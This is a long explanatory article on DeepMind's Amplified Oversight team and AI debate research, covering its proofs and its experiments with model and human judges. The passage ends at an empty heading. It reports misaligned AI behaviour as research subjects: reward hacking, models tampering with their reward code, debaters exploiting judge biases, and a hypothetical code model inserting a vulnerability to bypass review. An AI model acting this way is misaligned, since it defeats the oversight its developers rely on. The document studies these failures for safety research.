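# Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team and its research on AI debate

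## The team, the oversight problem and DeepMind's 2025 safety plan

Amplified Oversight is a research team at Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory. It belongs to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, DeepMind's main group working on technical ways to prevent existential risk from AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.) The team studies how people, or weaker AI systems, can give correct training feedback to a system more capable than they are. Most of its work concerns debate, in which two AIs argue and a judge picks the winner.

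The problem comes from the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Training therefore rewards whatever raters approve of, which is a decent stand-in for quality as long as they can tell good answers from bad ones. Once they can't, training rewards an answer that merely looks right as much as one that is right.

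*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out DeepMind's safety plan, gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check that a contract of several thousand pages does what the client wanted, so rating a single contract would be far too expensive. A second AI that has learned to find flaws in contracts could point to a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines really defeat the client's purpose.

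DeepMind calls this kind of help amplified oversight. Its standard is that feedback on a single output should be as good as a human could give who understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. "Reasons" here covers anything in the system or its training that could in principle predict the output, including biases that the system could not describe. Most of the field uses the term "scalable oversight". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, avoid that term because their goal does not necessarily include scaling to large numbers of situations, as monitoring does. A monitor has to use few enough resources to run on everything a model does, whereas amplified oversight aims to get one judgement right, even if that takes a lot of resources.

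### The debate game of 2018

The team's central method, debate, predates the team. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a simple game for training AIs. Two AIs see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which AI said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and each AI trains to maximise its chance of winning. After training, a user can take the opening answer without running the debate.

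Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one side thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The debaters don't list every argument for and against every destination. The full case is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. If an answer survives when a strong opponent chooses where to attack, that is evidence that it would also hold up on the branches nobody explored. For the same reason, one exposed flaw is enough to lose, unlike in competitive debating between people, where speakers are penalised for leaving points unanswered.

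Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question to settle separately for each setting. If the claim holds, they also hope that both AIs will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods will converge on this strategy, and that AIs trained this way will be about as capable as AIs trained without any safety measures. Both AIs may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Experimenters often assign one side to lie anyway, because if an honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy.

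Language models in 2018 were too weak for real debates, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. Their judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six pixels. Given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, two programs saw the whole image, one claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing three pixels each. The judge chose the honest program's digit on 88.9% of images. Much of the gain depended on making the dishonest program name its false digit in advance; without that rule, the figure was 74.4%. The setup favoured the honest program because neither program could lie about a pixel, whereas a debater using ordinary language can invent evidence.

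### The place of oversight in the 2025 plan

By April 2025, when Shah and colleagues published the plan, debate had become the leading candidate for its first step. They plan for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. They see nothing in current methods that would stop progress at the human level, so they do not want to rely on unaided human raters. Because time may be short, they favour measures that developers can quickly add to today's training methods.

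The plan divides the dangers into four areas. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately directs an AI to do harm. Misalignment occurs when the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes occur when the AI does not know its actions will cause harm. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and they think addressing structural risks often requires norms and institutions that no one developer can create.

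The plan's first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the intended goal. Developers train the model using sound judgements of its outputs, which amplified oversight is meant to provide. They then widen the range of situations it meets in training so that its good behaviour carries over to new ones, a step called robust training. The second line of defence is to limit the harm a misaligned model can do, through monitoring and computer security.

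Shah and colleagues focused their oversight work mainly on debate, partly because its theory lets them study some of the problem before superhuman AI exists, and they can test other parts now with language models. The main alternative they mention is weak-to-strong generalisation, which accepts flawed human feedback and tries to train the model so that it still learns what the humans meant. They are more hopeful about improving the feedback than about understanding and controlling how a model generalises from bad feedback.

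Debate breaks a hard question down until a person can judge what is left, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people make systematic errors on simple questions too. Learned reward models, for instance, tend to favour longer answers, perhaps because raters like informative answers, which happen to be longer, or because tired raters use length as a rule of thumb. Raters also tend to endorse answers that match their own views, and models trained on their ratings learn to flatter. Shah and colleagues suggest avoiding questions where the bias is extreme, or modelling the bias and correcting for it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had similarly worried that perhaps no argument would change the mind of a judge who already believes a falsehood. They proposed taking a majority vote among several judges, or working out which questions people can't judge reliably.

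Bias may matter more in debate than in ordinary rating, because the debaters are training against the judge and will find whatever sways it. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, presented evidence of this at a March 2026 meeting held by the research organisation FAR.AI. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit a judge's systematic biases.

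Some of a model's reasons can't be put into words. A model may choose an action because of statistical patterns across a huge dataset, or because of a concept it has learned from experience that has no short description. Such reasons count under the team's definition, so a good overseer should take them into account, but a debater can only pass on what it can express. Shah and colleagues state the requirement without offering a method that meets it. The problem looks more like a limit of debate itself than a defect that better training would remove.

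Debate also faces practical obstacles. The judge has to weigh opposing arguments, which takes more patience from a human, and better reasoning from a language model, than ordinary rating does. Choosing tasks is also hard, because debate adds little on tasks that RLHF can already handle, and training cannot start on tasks too difficult for today's models to argue about well.

### Why good oversight would not be enough

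The plan describes two sources of misalignment, and amplified oversight targets the first. This is specification gaming, in which the reward or the training data favour behaviour the designers did not want, as when raters reward flattery and the model learns to flatter. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits everything it saw in training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. This could still happen even if every reward in training were correct.

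One of the plan's scenarios shows how the second can happen. A model writes code, human programmers review it, and the model earns reward when its changes go live. It might learn the goal of writing good code or the goal of getting its changes deployed. If the reviewers were flawless, only good code would pass, so both goals would produce the same behaviour throughout training. But once the developers gave it more permissions and less supervision, a model pursuing only deployment could add a vulnerability that let it release code without review. Every reward during training was correct, so a better judge would have helped only if training had also included situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

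Shah and colleagues had already conceded in their 2024 summary that even perfect amplified oversight was not clearly sufficient, and listed adversarial training, uncertainty estimation and monitoring among the other work needed. But the two sources interact. The 2025 plan cites an experiment in which models were trained in settings that rewarded minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. These models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that set their reward. So better oversight might also prevent some bad generalisation, by stopping the minor gaming that a model would otherwise build on.

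Some readers of the plan raised a more basic objection in online discussion, that amplified oversight seems to assume what it is supposed to deliver. They argued that if developers must first give the judge, or the opposing debater, the goal of finding the truth, they must already know how to align an AI. A defender replied that the debaters don't need this goal, because each is trained to win and the hope is that exposing a real flaw wins. The defender accepted that the judge must have this goal, but saw no great problem in that, and agreed that reinforcement learning in practice may not find the behaviour that theory predicts. Another question was whether an AI agent would have to keep stopping work for debates. It would not, because the debate can take place afterwards.

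The reply answers the circularity objection for the debaters, but it relies heavily on the judge, which is often a language model with faults of its own.

### The team and its changing surroundings

Before Amplified Oversight had its present name, DeepMind had a Scalable Alignment team. Geoffrey Irving led that team after leaving OpenAI and continued the work on debate there. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), all at Google DeepMind, redesigned the debate game so that the honest side needs far less computation. Irving has since moved to the UK AI Security Institute, where he is chief scientist according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The institute now also researches debate. Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, describes scalable oversight as the initial focus of the institute's alignment team, whose research agenda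 Irving co-wrote.

The 2024 summary listed amplified oversight as one of three "big bets" at DeepMind over the previous year and a half. The others were frontier safety, which includes testing whether models are capable of catastrophic harm, and interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. The wider group grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the part of 2024 that the summary covers. It then had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who is counted.

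Author lists give some idea of who does the oversight work. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post from August 2026, lists Jonah Brown-Cohen, Zachary Kenton and "the Amplified Oversight Team" as its authors. Sophie Bridgers, Rishub Jain and Rory Greig worked with Rohin Shah on AI assistance for human raters, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, 2024) presents as a goal for amplified oversight. Bridgers came from cognitive science, and mentions in the talk *Scalable Oversight* an earlier research interest in how people learn to exploit loopholes. Brown-Cohen, Kenton, Bridgers, Jain and Greig are all core contributors to the 2025 plan. Shah leads the wider group (Farquhar and Shah, 2026, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*).

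*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) reports that most of the Amplified Oversight team's effort was going into empirical work on debate, none of it yet published, and refers readers to a talk for the approach and motivation. Outsiders had already seen some of this line of work at the London workshop in March, where Kenton spoke about the relevance of scalable oversight and Greig showed that debate can reduce reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. Since 2024, the team had also published a theoretical protocol called prover-estimator debate and a training method called MONA, which removes the incentive for reward hacks that take several steps.

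Meanwhile, the wider group around the team had changed its mind about working on current models. It used to avoid work that was a priority for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, because it took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. Shah and Farquhar now think that current models probably resemble the systems that will substantially speed up AI research, so progress in aligning them has a good chance of carrying over. They also want to be ready in case near-future Gemini models drive that research. In Deep Alignment, a newer area of its work, the group therefore works closely with the Gemini teams to get its methods into production. Shah and Farquhar still describe Amplified Oversight by its older, longer-range aim of letting weak overseers give good incentives to strong systems, ideally including superhuman ones.

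## What the proofs show about debate

In the mathematical work on debate, researchers replace the human judge with a fast but limited algorithm and ask which questions it could settle by hearing two stronger algorithms argue. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are quick to compute. If one AI can give the judge evidence, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, as with a sudoku.

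Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if two opponents debate optimally, a judge that runs in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

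One of their examples is counting the primes below a million. Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range, which together determine her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob names a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range would add only one round.

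But Bob has to know which half-count is wrong, and he may have to count the primes himself to find out. This is easy below a million, but no known method could do it in a feasible time for numbers hundreds of digits long. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. With real AIs, an honest debater could lose because finding the flaw takes more computation than it has, while a liar only has to make up a number. Irving and colleagues offered the result as an analogy and did not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

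### Doubly-efficient debate

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computation. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. The dishonest debater may still use unlimited computation.

The proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that returns a yes-or-no answer to one small question. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person answers. The debaters can also consult it, but their queries represent a trained model predicting what a person would answer. Only the judge's queries take human time, so a good protocol uses few of them.

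The black box is also the reason there are two debaters. Complexity theorists have known since the early 1990s how a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. But those methods need a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, and the general theorems are false when some steps are calls to a black box.

A debate protocol has to meet two conditions. Say Alice claims that the answer is yes and Bob disputes it. Completeness means that if she is right, an honest Alice convinces the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does. Soundness means that if she is wrong, an honest Bob limits the probability that the judge accepts her claim to at most s, whatever Alice does. Here c is above 1/2 and s is below it. Repeating the debate and taking a majority vote widens the gap between them.

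In the simplest protocol that uses few human answers, Alice writes out all T steps of her computation, and Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong. The judge looks up the earlier results that step depends on and checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps doesn't follow, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. If all her steps are right, any step Bob names will pass the check.

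Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this "debate with cross-examination." The judge can look up any part of the transcript without reading the rest, and everyone can question copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. With language models, a developer can create such a copy by deleting the earlier messages from the model's context.

Their Theorem 5.3 covers any problem that a computation can decide in T steps using l-bit questions to an oracle, which stands for human judgment. The honest debater always wins. Each honest debater runs in time O(T log T), meaning at most a constant multiple of T log T. The judge runs in time O(l log T) and makes O(1) oracle queries, so the number of questions humans must answer has a fixed limit, however long the argument becomes.

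### Noisy human answers

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which the oracle's answers are random. Their example is a meta-analysis of whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and combine the results statistically.

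Alice carries out the plan. At each step that needs judgement, she states how likely a person is to answer yes. For one study, she might put the chance that a rater would find a clear flaw at 3/4. The two debaters then jointly draw a random number, which neither can control alone, to decide with those odds whether the study counts as flawed. Bob can stop the debate at any step. If he stops it here, the judge asks many raters about the study. Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final result stands.

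Small errors could add up. If Alice shades each of T probabilities by about 1/T, no single step looks wrong, but together they may change the conclusion. The proof therefore requires the computation M to be K-Lipschitz at the true oracle O. For any other oracle O′, this means:

sup over x of |P[M^O(x) = 1] − P[M^O′(x) = 1]| < K · sup over z of |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|

Here x ranges over inputs to the computation, z over questions to the oracle, and "sup" is the largest value (strictly, the least upper bound). In words, if the chance of a yes to each oracle question shifts by at most one percentage point, the chance of the computation ending in a yes shifts by less than K percentage points.

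Under this condition, Theorem 6.2 gives a protocol with O(K²) oracle queries, completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. This means that an honest Alice with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time, and an Alice with a false claim wins at most 40% of the time against an honest Bob. Every T-step computation meets the condition for some K proportional to T, but with K that large, the judge could just check every step instead. The protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

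Even with K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million human answers to a single question. The protocol sets d = 150K, which is 150, and the judge draws r = 192d² log 100 samples, which is 192 × 22,500 × 4.6 with the natural logarithm. The judge needs so many because it has to detect an error of 1/(4d), or one part in 600. The number is "constant" only in the sense that it does not depend on T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version has different constants, which they advise readers to trust over those in the paper, so 20 million is only a guide.

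A more serious limitation is that both protocols work only if somebody writes out the full argument in steps that a person with enough time could check. Alice may devise the plan herself, but she must then justify it in writing. An AI may well reach correct conclusions for which no written argument of manageable length exists.

### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate avoids the long transcript. Alice splits a claim into a few subclaims, Bob picks one to dispute, Alice splits that one, and so on, as in the prime-counting example. But a liar can split a false claim so that everyone knows there is a flaw somewhere and nobody can find it. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020, after it had come up unplanned in experiments.

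*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and asserts, for each range, that it contains no factor. A fast test tells Bob that the number is not prime, so at least one assertion must be false. To identify a false one, he would have to find a factor, and RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that quickly. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either.

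### Prover-estimator debate

In their solution, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

Bob first gives a probability for the main claim, and Alice earns an opening reward if a random draw with that probability matches her answer. She then splits the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over them, showing how likely each one is and how they depend on one another. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until, in the last round, a person answers a small question.

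Suppose Bob gives a claim probability p and the claim's outcome is z (1 for true, 0 for false). Alice's payoff is z − p if she said p was too low and p − z if she said it was too high. Bob's payoff is the reverse. A human answer supplies z only in the last round, so in earlier rounds the protocol draws z from Bob's own probabilities for the next layer of subclaims. This penalizes Bob for being inconsistent from one round to the next.

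Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on 100 subclaims all being true. One is false, and nobody can tell which. Bob can honestly report that exactly one is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He gives the main claim probability 0 and each subclaim 0.99. If Alice picks a subclaim and says 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says 0.99 is too high. To gain on average, she would have to know something about the location of the flaw that Bob's estimates don't reflect. In the proof, Bob builds his estimates by consulting Alice's strategy, so he can include whatever she can tell.

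Bob needs a joint distribution over the subclaims because, if he had to treat them as independent, a probability of 0.99 for each would imply a 37% chance that all 100 were true, and Alice could profit from the conflict with his original 0. The joint distribution also makes Bob's strategy large. In the theorem, its size grows as 2^(3q) for q subclaims, so the 100-part case is useful for intuition, but the guarantee is meant for small, fixed q.

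Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can give the same numbers, 0 for the main claim and 0.99 for each subclaim. Alice can correctly object that 0.99 is too low, but this earns her only 0.01. The protocol barely distinguishes this debate from the previous one, even though Alice is now honest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest Alice's argument to be stable so that she can win. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its 100 parts has ρ = 100, because a 1% chance of error in each part can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. By contrast, if two thirds of studies find a drug effective, the claim that most do has ρ = 4, because Bob has to overturn a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the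 favourable ones, to overturn it. If he denies this conclusion outright, his probability for some study must be off by at least 0.25, and Alice can challenge that error.

False arguments lose on average whether or not they are stable, because Bob can find probabilities that Alice cannot distinguish from the true ones, however she splits the claim. The risk with an unstable argument is therefore that the judge will wrongly reject it when it is true. An AI that writes code could make its argument more stable by supplying overlapping tests, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single test.

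In a debate with d rounds, an honest Alice who knows the answers to all her subclaims and argues stably has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Against a suitable Bob, any Alice averages at most that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Alice therefore answers almost all questions correctly at a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. For training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

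The first preprint, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed it, and are listed as authors on the corrected version of July 2026. The error was in the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken alone. The two can differ greatly. In the 100-part example, each subclaim taken alone has probability 0.99, but given that the other 99 are true, the last one is certainly false.

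### The barrier for sensitive arguments

Li and Xun then designed a simpler protocol with Chen and Brown-Cohen, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). Alice splits her claim into parts and states an answer for each. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the parts, using a measure that turns out to be equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, with odds he works out from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part.

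Suppose Alice claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when most do not. She must have miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supportive, so a paper picked at random from that list is miscounted with probability at least 1/4. If she instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support it, a single miscounted paper could overturn the majority, and Bob can have her disqualified.

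Over d levels, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, whereas fully checking a tree with 99 branches at each level would take about 970,000 queries. Bob never needs to know which part is false, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. The guarantee also covers every individual question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

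Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better while treating human judgement as a black box. If even the best way of splitting a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d human answers. This is a problem for arguments in which every step matters, such as mathematical proofs or the claim that a program has no security holes, which a single hole makes false. For the mathematical parts of an argument, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters supply proofs that a computer can check and keeping debate for the fuzzier parts. Otherwise, theorists will have to make assumptions about how human judgement works, which none of the earlier theory of debate does.

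### Reading costs, single provers and judge errors

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. It shows that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to inspect only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input. The paper puts this at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. For a computation that takes s logic gates, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, or about 43 for a trillion gates. The judge reads which gate Bob disputes, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. But the debaters have unlimited computation, as in 2018, and looking up a bit is much easier than judging a contested claim.

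In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on having two equally able AIs, one of them truthful, so they try to use only one. They succeed in two special cases. In one, the final answer stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong, so the verifier can spot-check. In the other, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, a very regular kind of function that could represent a database but is unlikely to represent human judgement. The spot-checking case depends on much the same property as debate. Li and colleagues point out that, for a single step, this robustness is a special case of the low sensitivity they require. Arguments therefore still need to survive a few errors, even without a second debater. The single-AI method also needs the whole computation fixed in advance, whereas in debate Alice can break the problem down as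 she goes.

The main debate theorems also take the human-judgement oracle as the standard of truth. They allow it to be noisy but assume it has no systematic bias of the sort Voudouris found debaters exploiting. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) allows the judge to be wrong. It also studies learning, which most earlier proofs leave out. A proof that honesty is a winning strategy does not show that training will find it. In the paper's model, the debaters don't know in advance how the judge decides. Each round brings a new question, one debater proposes an answer, the two argue, and both see the verdict but never the true answer.

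In some of these problems, cooperating debaters learn the right answers after a fixed number of mistakes, but opposing debaters can never learn them. A few errors by the judge can also cause many more by the debaters. For every constant d above 1, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that cooperating debaters can learn with d mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in k rounds, every learner makes at least on the order of d × k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, the error rate eventually falls to about the share of labels that are wrong. In debate, a judge who errs in 1% of rounds could leave the debaters wrong in far more than 1%. These problems are worst cases built for a proof, and it is unknown how often real questions resemble them.

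## Tests with prompted models and human raters

The main proofs take human judgement as the standard of truth, so they do not show how often real judges will be fooled. To find out, researchers have mostly prompted existing models to debate, without training them for it, and counted how often a judge picks the right answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reported the team's first large test of this kind. Most earlier experiments had used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, with mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two turns of debate between people did not significantly help judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) found a benefit with strong human debaters, but not with GPT-4 debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found a benefit with language models as debaters. Their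 judges could see only the parts of the text that the debaters quoted. The quotations alone seem to have helped more than quotations and arguments together, so the arguments may have contributed very little to the benefit.

### The 2024 test with model judges

Kenton and colleagues therefore included tasks on which the judge sees everything the debaters see. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave every question two possible answers. The experiments took about 5 million model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models served as judges: Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now several generations old, but later researchers still compare their results with this study's.

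In the three extractive tasks, only the debaters can read the article. They quote from it, and a program marks for the judge whether each quotation is genuine. The five closed tasks, which include school mathematics, logic and very hard science questions, have no article, so the judge's only disadvantage is that it is less capable than the debaters. One multimodal task adds images, which both the debaters and the judge can see.

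In debate, two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro defended opposite answers over three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. At each turn, the debater wrote four drafts and used the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive. In consultancy, a single copy argued for one answer while the judge questioned it. The researchers assigned the consultant its answer, which was wrong in half the runs. In direct question answering, the judge answered alone, both with and without the article on the extractive tasks.

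Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues call the gap on the image questions significant in their main text but not in their appendix. Debate compared less well with the judge answering alone. The table shows the judge's accuracy after a debate and when answering alone, without the article. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if debate made no difference, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered significant.

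| Judge | Extractive tasks | Closed tasks | Multimodal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it just read the article. On the closed tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to make use of a debate. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the closest match to a person overseeing a stronger AI, and only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate.

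Debate's win over consultancy is less impressive because consultancy is probably a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues accept. A judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50%, since half of them defend the wrong answer. The researchers chose this set-up to imitate the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In practice, a capable model left to choose its own answer will be right more than half the time.

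Judges were no more accurate after three rounds of debate than after one. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to make the debaters more persuasive, but it didn't make judges more accurate. This is a mild warning about training debaters to win, since picking the most persuasive draft is a crude version of that training. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or made it less accurate, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning instead of the debaters'.

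The researchers also ran one-turn debates between models of different strengths and gave each model an Elo rating. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the true answer, which must be true for debate to work. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but the effect was small and appeared mainly on the extractive tasks.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges limited how well debate worked. Developers tune language models to answer questions directly, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates, and some training in it might help. The transcripts fit this explanation. The researchers read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had picked the wrong side. In 11, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's case. They also read 12 failures on TruthfulQA, whose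 questions tend to draw out common falsehoods. Half of those involved ambiguous questions that the dishonest debater had interpreted in its own favour.

### Letting the debater choose its answer

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. In open debate, one debater chooses its answer and the other has to oppose it. For these comparisons, Kenton and colleagues reused existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones.

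A judge who agreed with every consultant would now score 84% on the closed tasks, and the judges did tend to agree, whether the consultant was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted right ones somewhat less often. Overall, open debate was less accurate than open consultancy on the extractive tasks. On the other tasks, the two methods were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and debate was less accurate with weaker judges.

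Open consultancy was therefore at least as good as debate for someone who only wants to know which answer to trust. The case for debate depends on using the verdicts as training rewards. If a judge accepts a mistake that the model presents confidently, training teaches the model to repeat it, so catching more mistakes may justify losing some correct verdicts. But in debate, each correct verdict lost also rewards the opponent for defending a falsehood.

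### Human raters and an AI fact-checker

Most of these experiments used models in place of human judges. Bridgers and colleagues instead studied whether human raters and an AI could check facts better together than either could alone. Their test set was 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, each reliably labelled as accurate or inaccurate. The AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

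The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and majority votes among raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority votes were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data.

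Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, unaided raters averaged 69.3%. Search results with quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%, and no other form of help gave a significant improvement. Raters who saw the evidence scored 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, against 71.3% for unaided raters, and did no worse than them when it was wrong.

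Other groups also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, some with its confidence and some without. They scored about 85% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than people with no help. They trusted the AI too much, even though the researchers had warned them that its verdict could be wrong. Showing the verdict and confidence without the reasoning also led to overtrust.

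One group saw something like a one-turn debate, with one write-up arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. These raters didn't overtrust the AI, but they were no more accurate than unaided raters and significantly less accurate than those who saw only evidence. They may have ignored the write-ups, which contained twice as much text as the next-longest form of help. The researchers also hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

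When raters with evidence handled the low-confidence sentences and the AI handled the rest, accuracy reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of this, because raters from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round, unaided raters averaged 82.7% across all sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

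Rishub Jain, one of the study's lead authors, later led two follow-ups on other kinds of task, with less encouraging results. In one, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,886 questions on topics including factual knowledge, long documents and deception. Combining human and AI answers gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not reliably indicate which ones.

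In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found more room for improvement across 3,957 safety-related items. On 12.7% of all items, groups of three unaided raters were right and the AI was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between them would have raised accuracy from the AI's 65.3% to 78.0%. The methods they tried were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two alone. Raters also overtrusted the AI again. Unaided groups correctly answered 36.7% of the items the AI got wrong, but groups shown up to three candidate answers from the AI, each with a rationale, correctly answered only 20.6%.

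### When a critic helps a model judge

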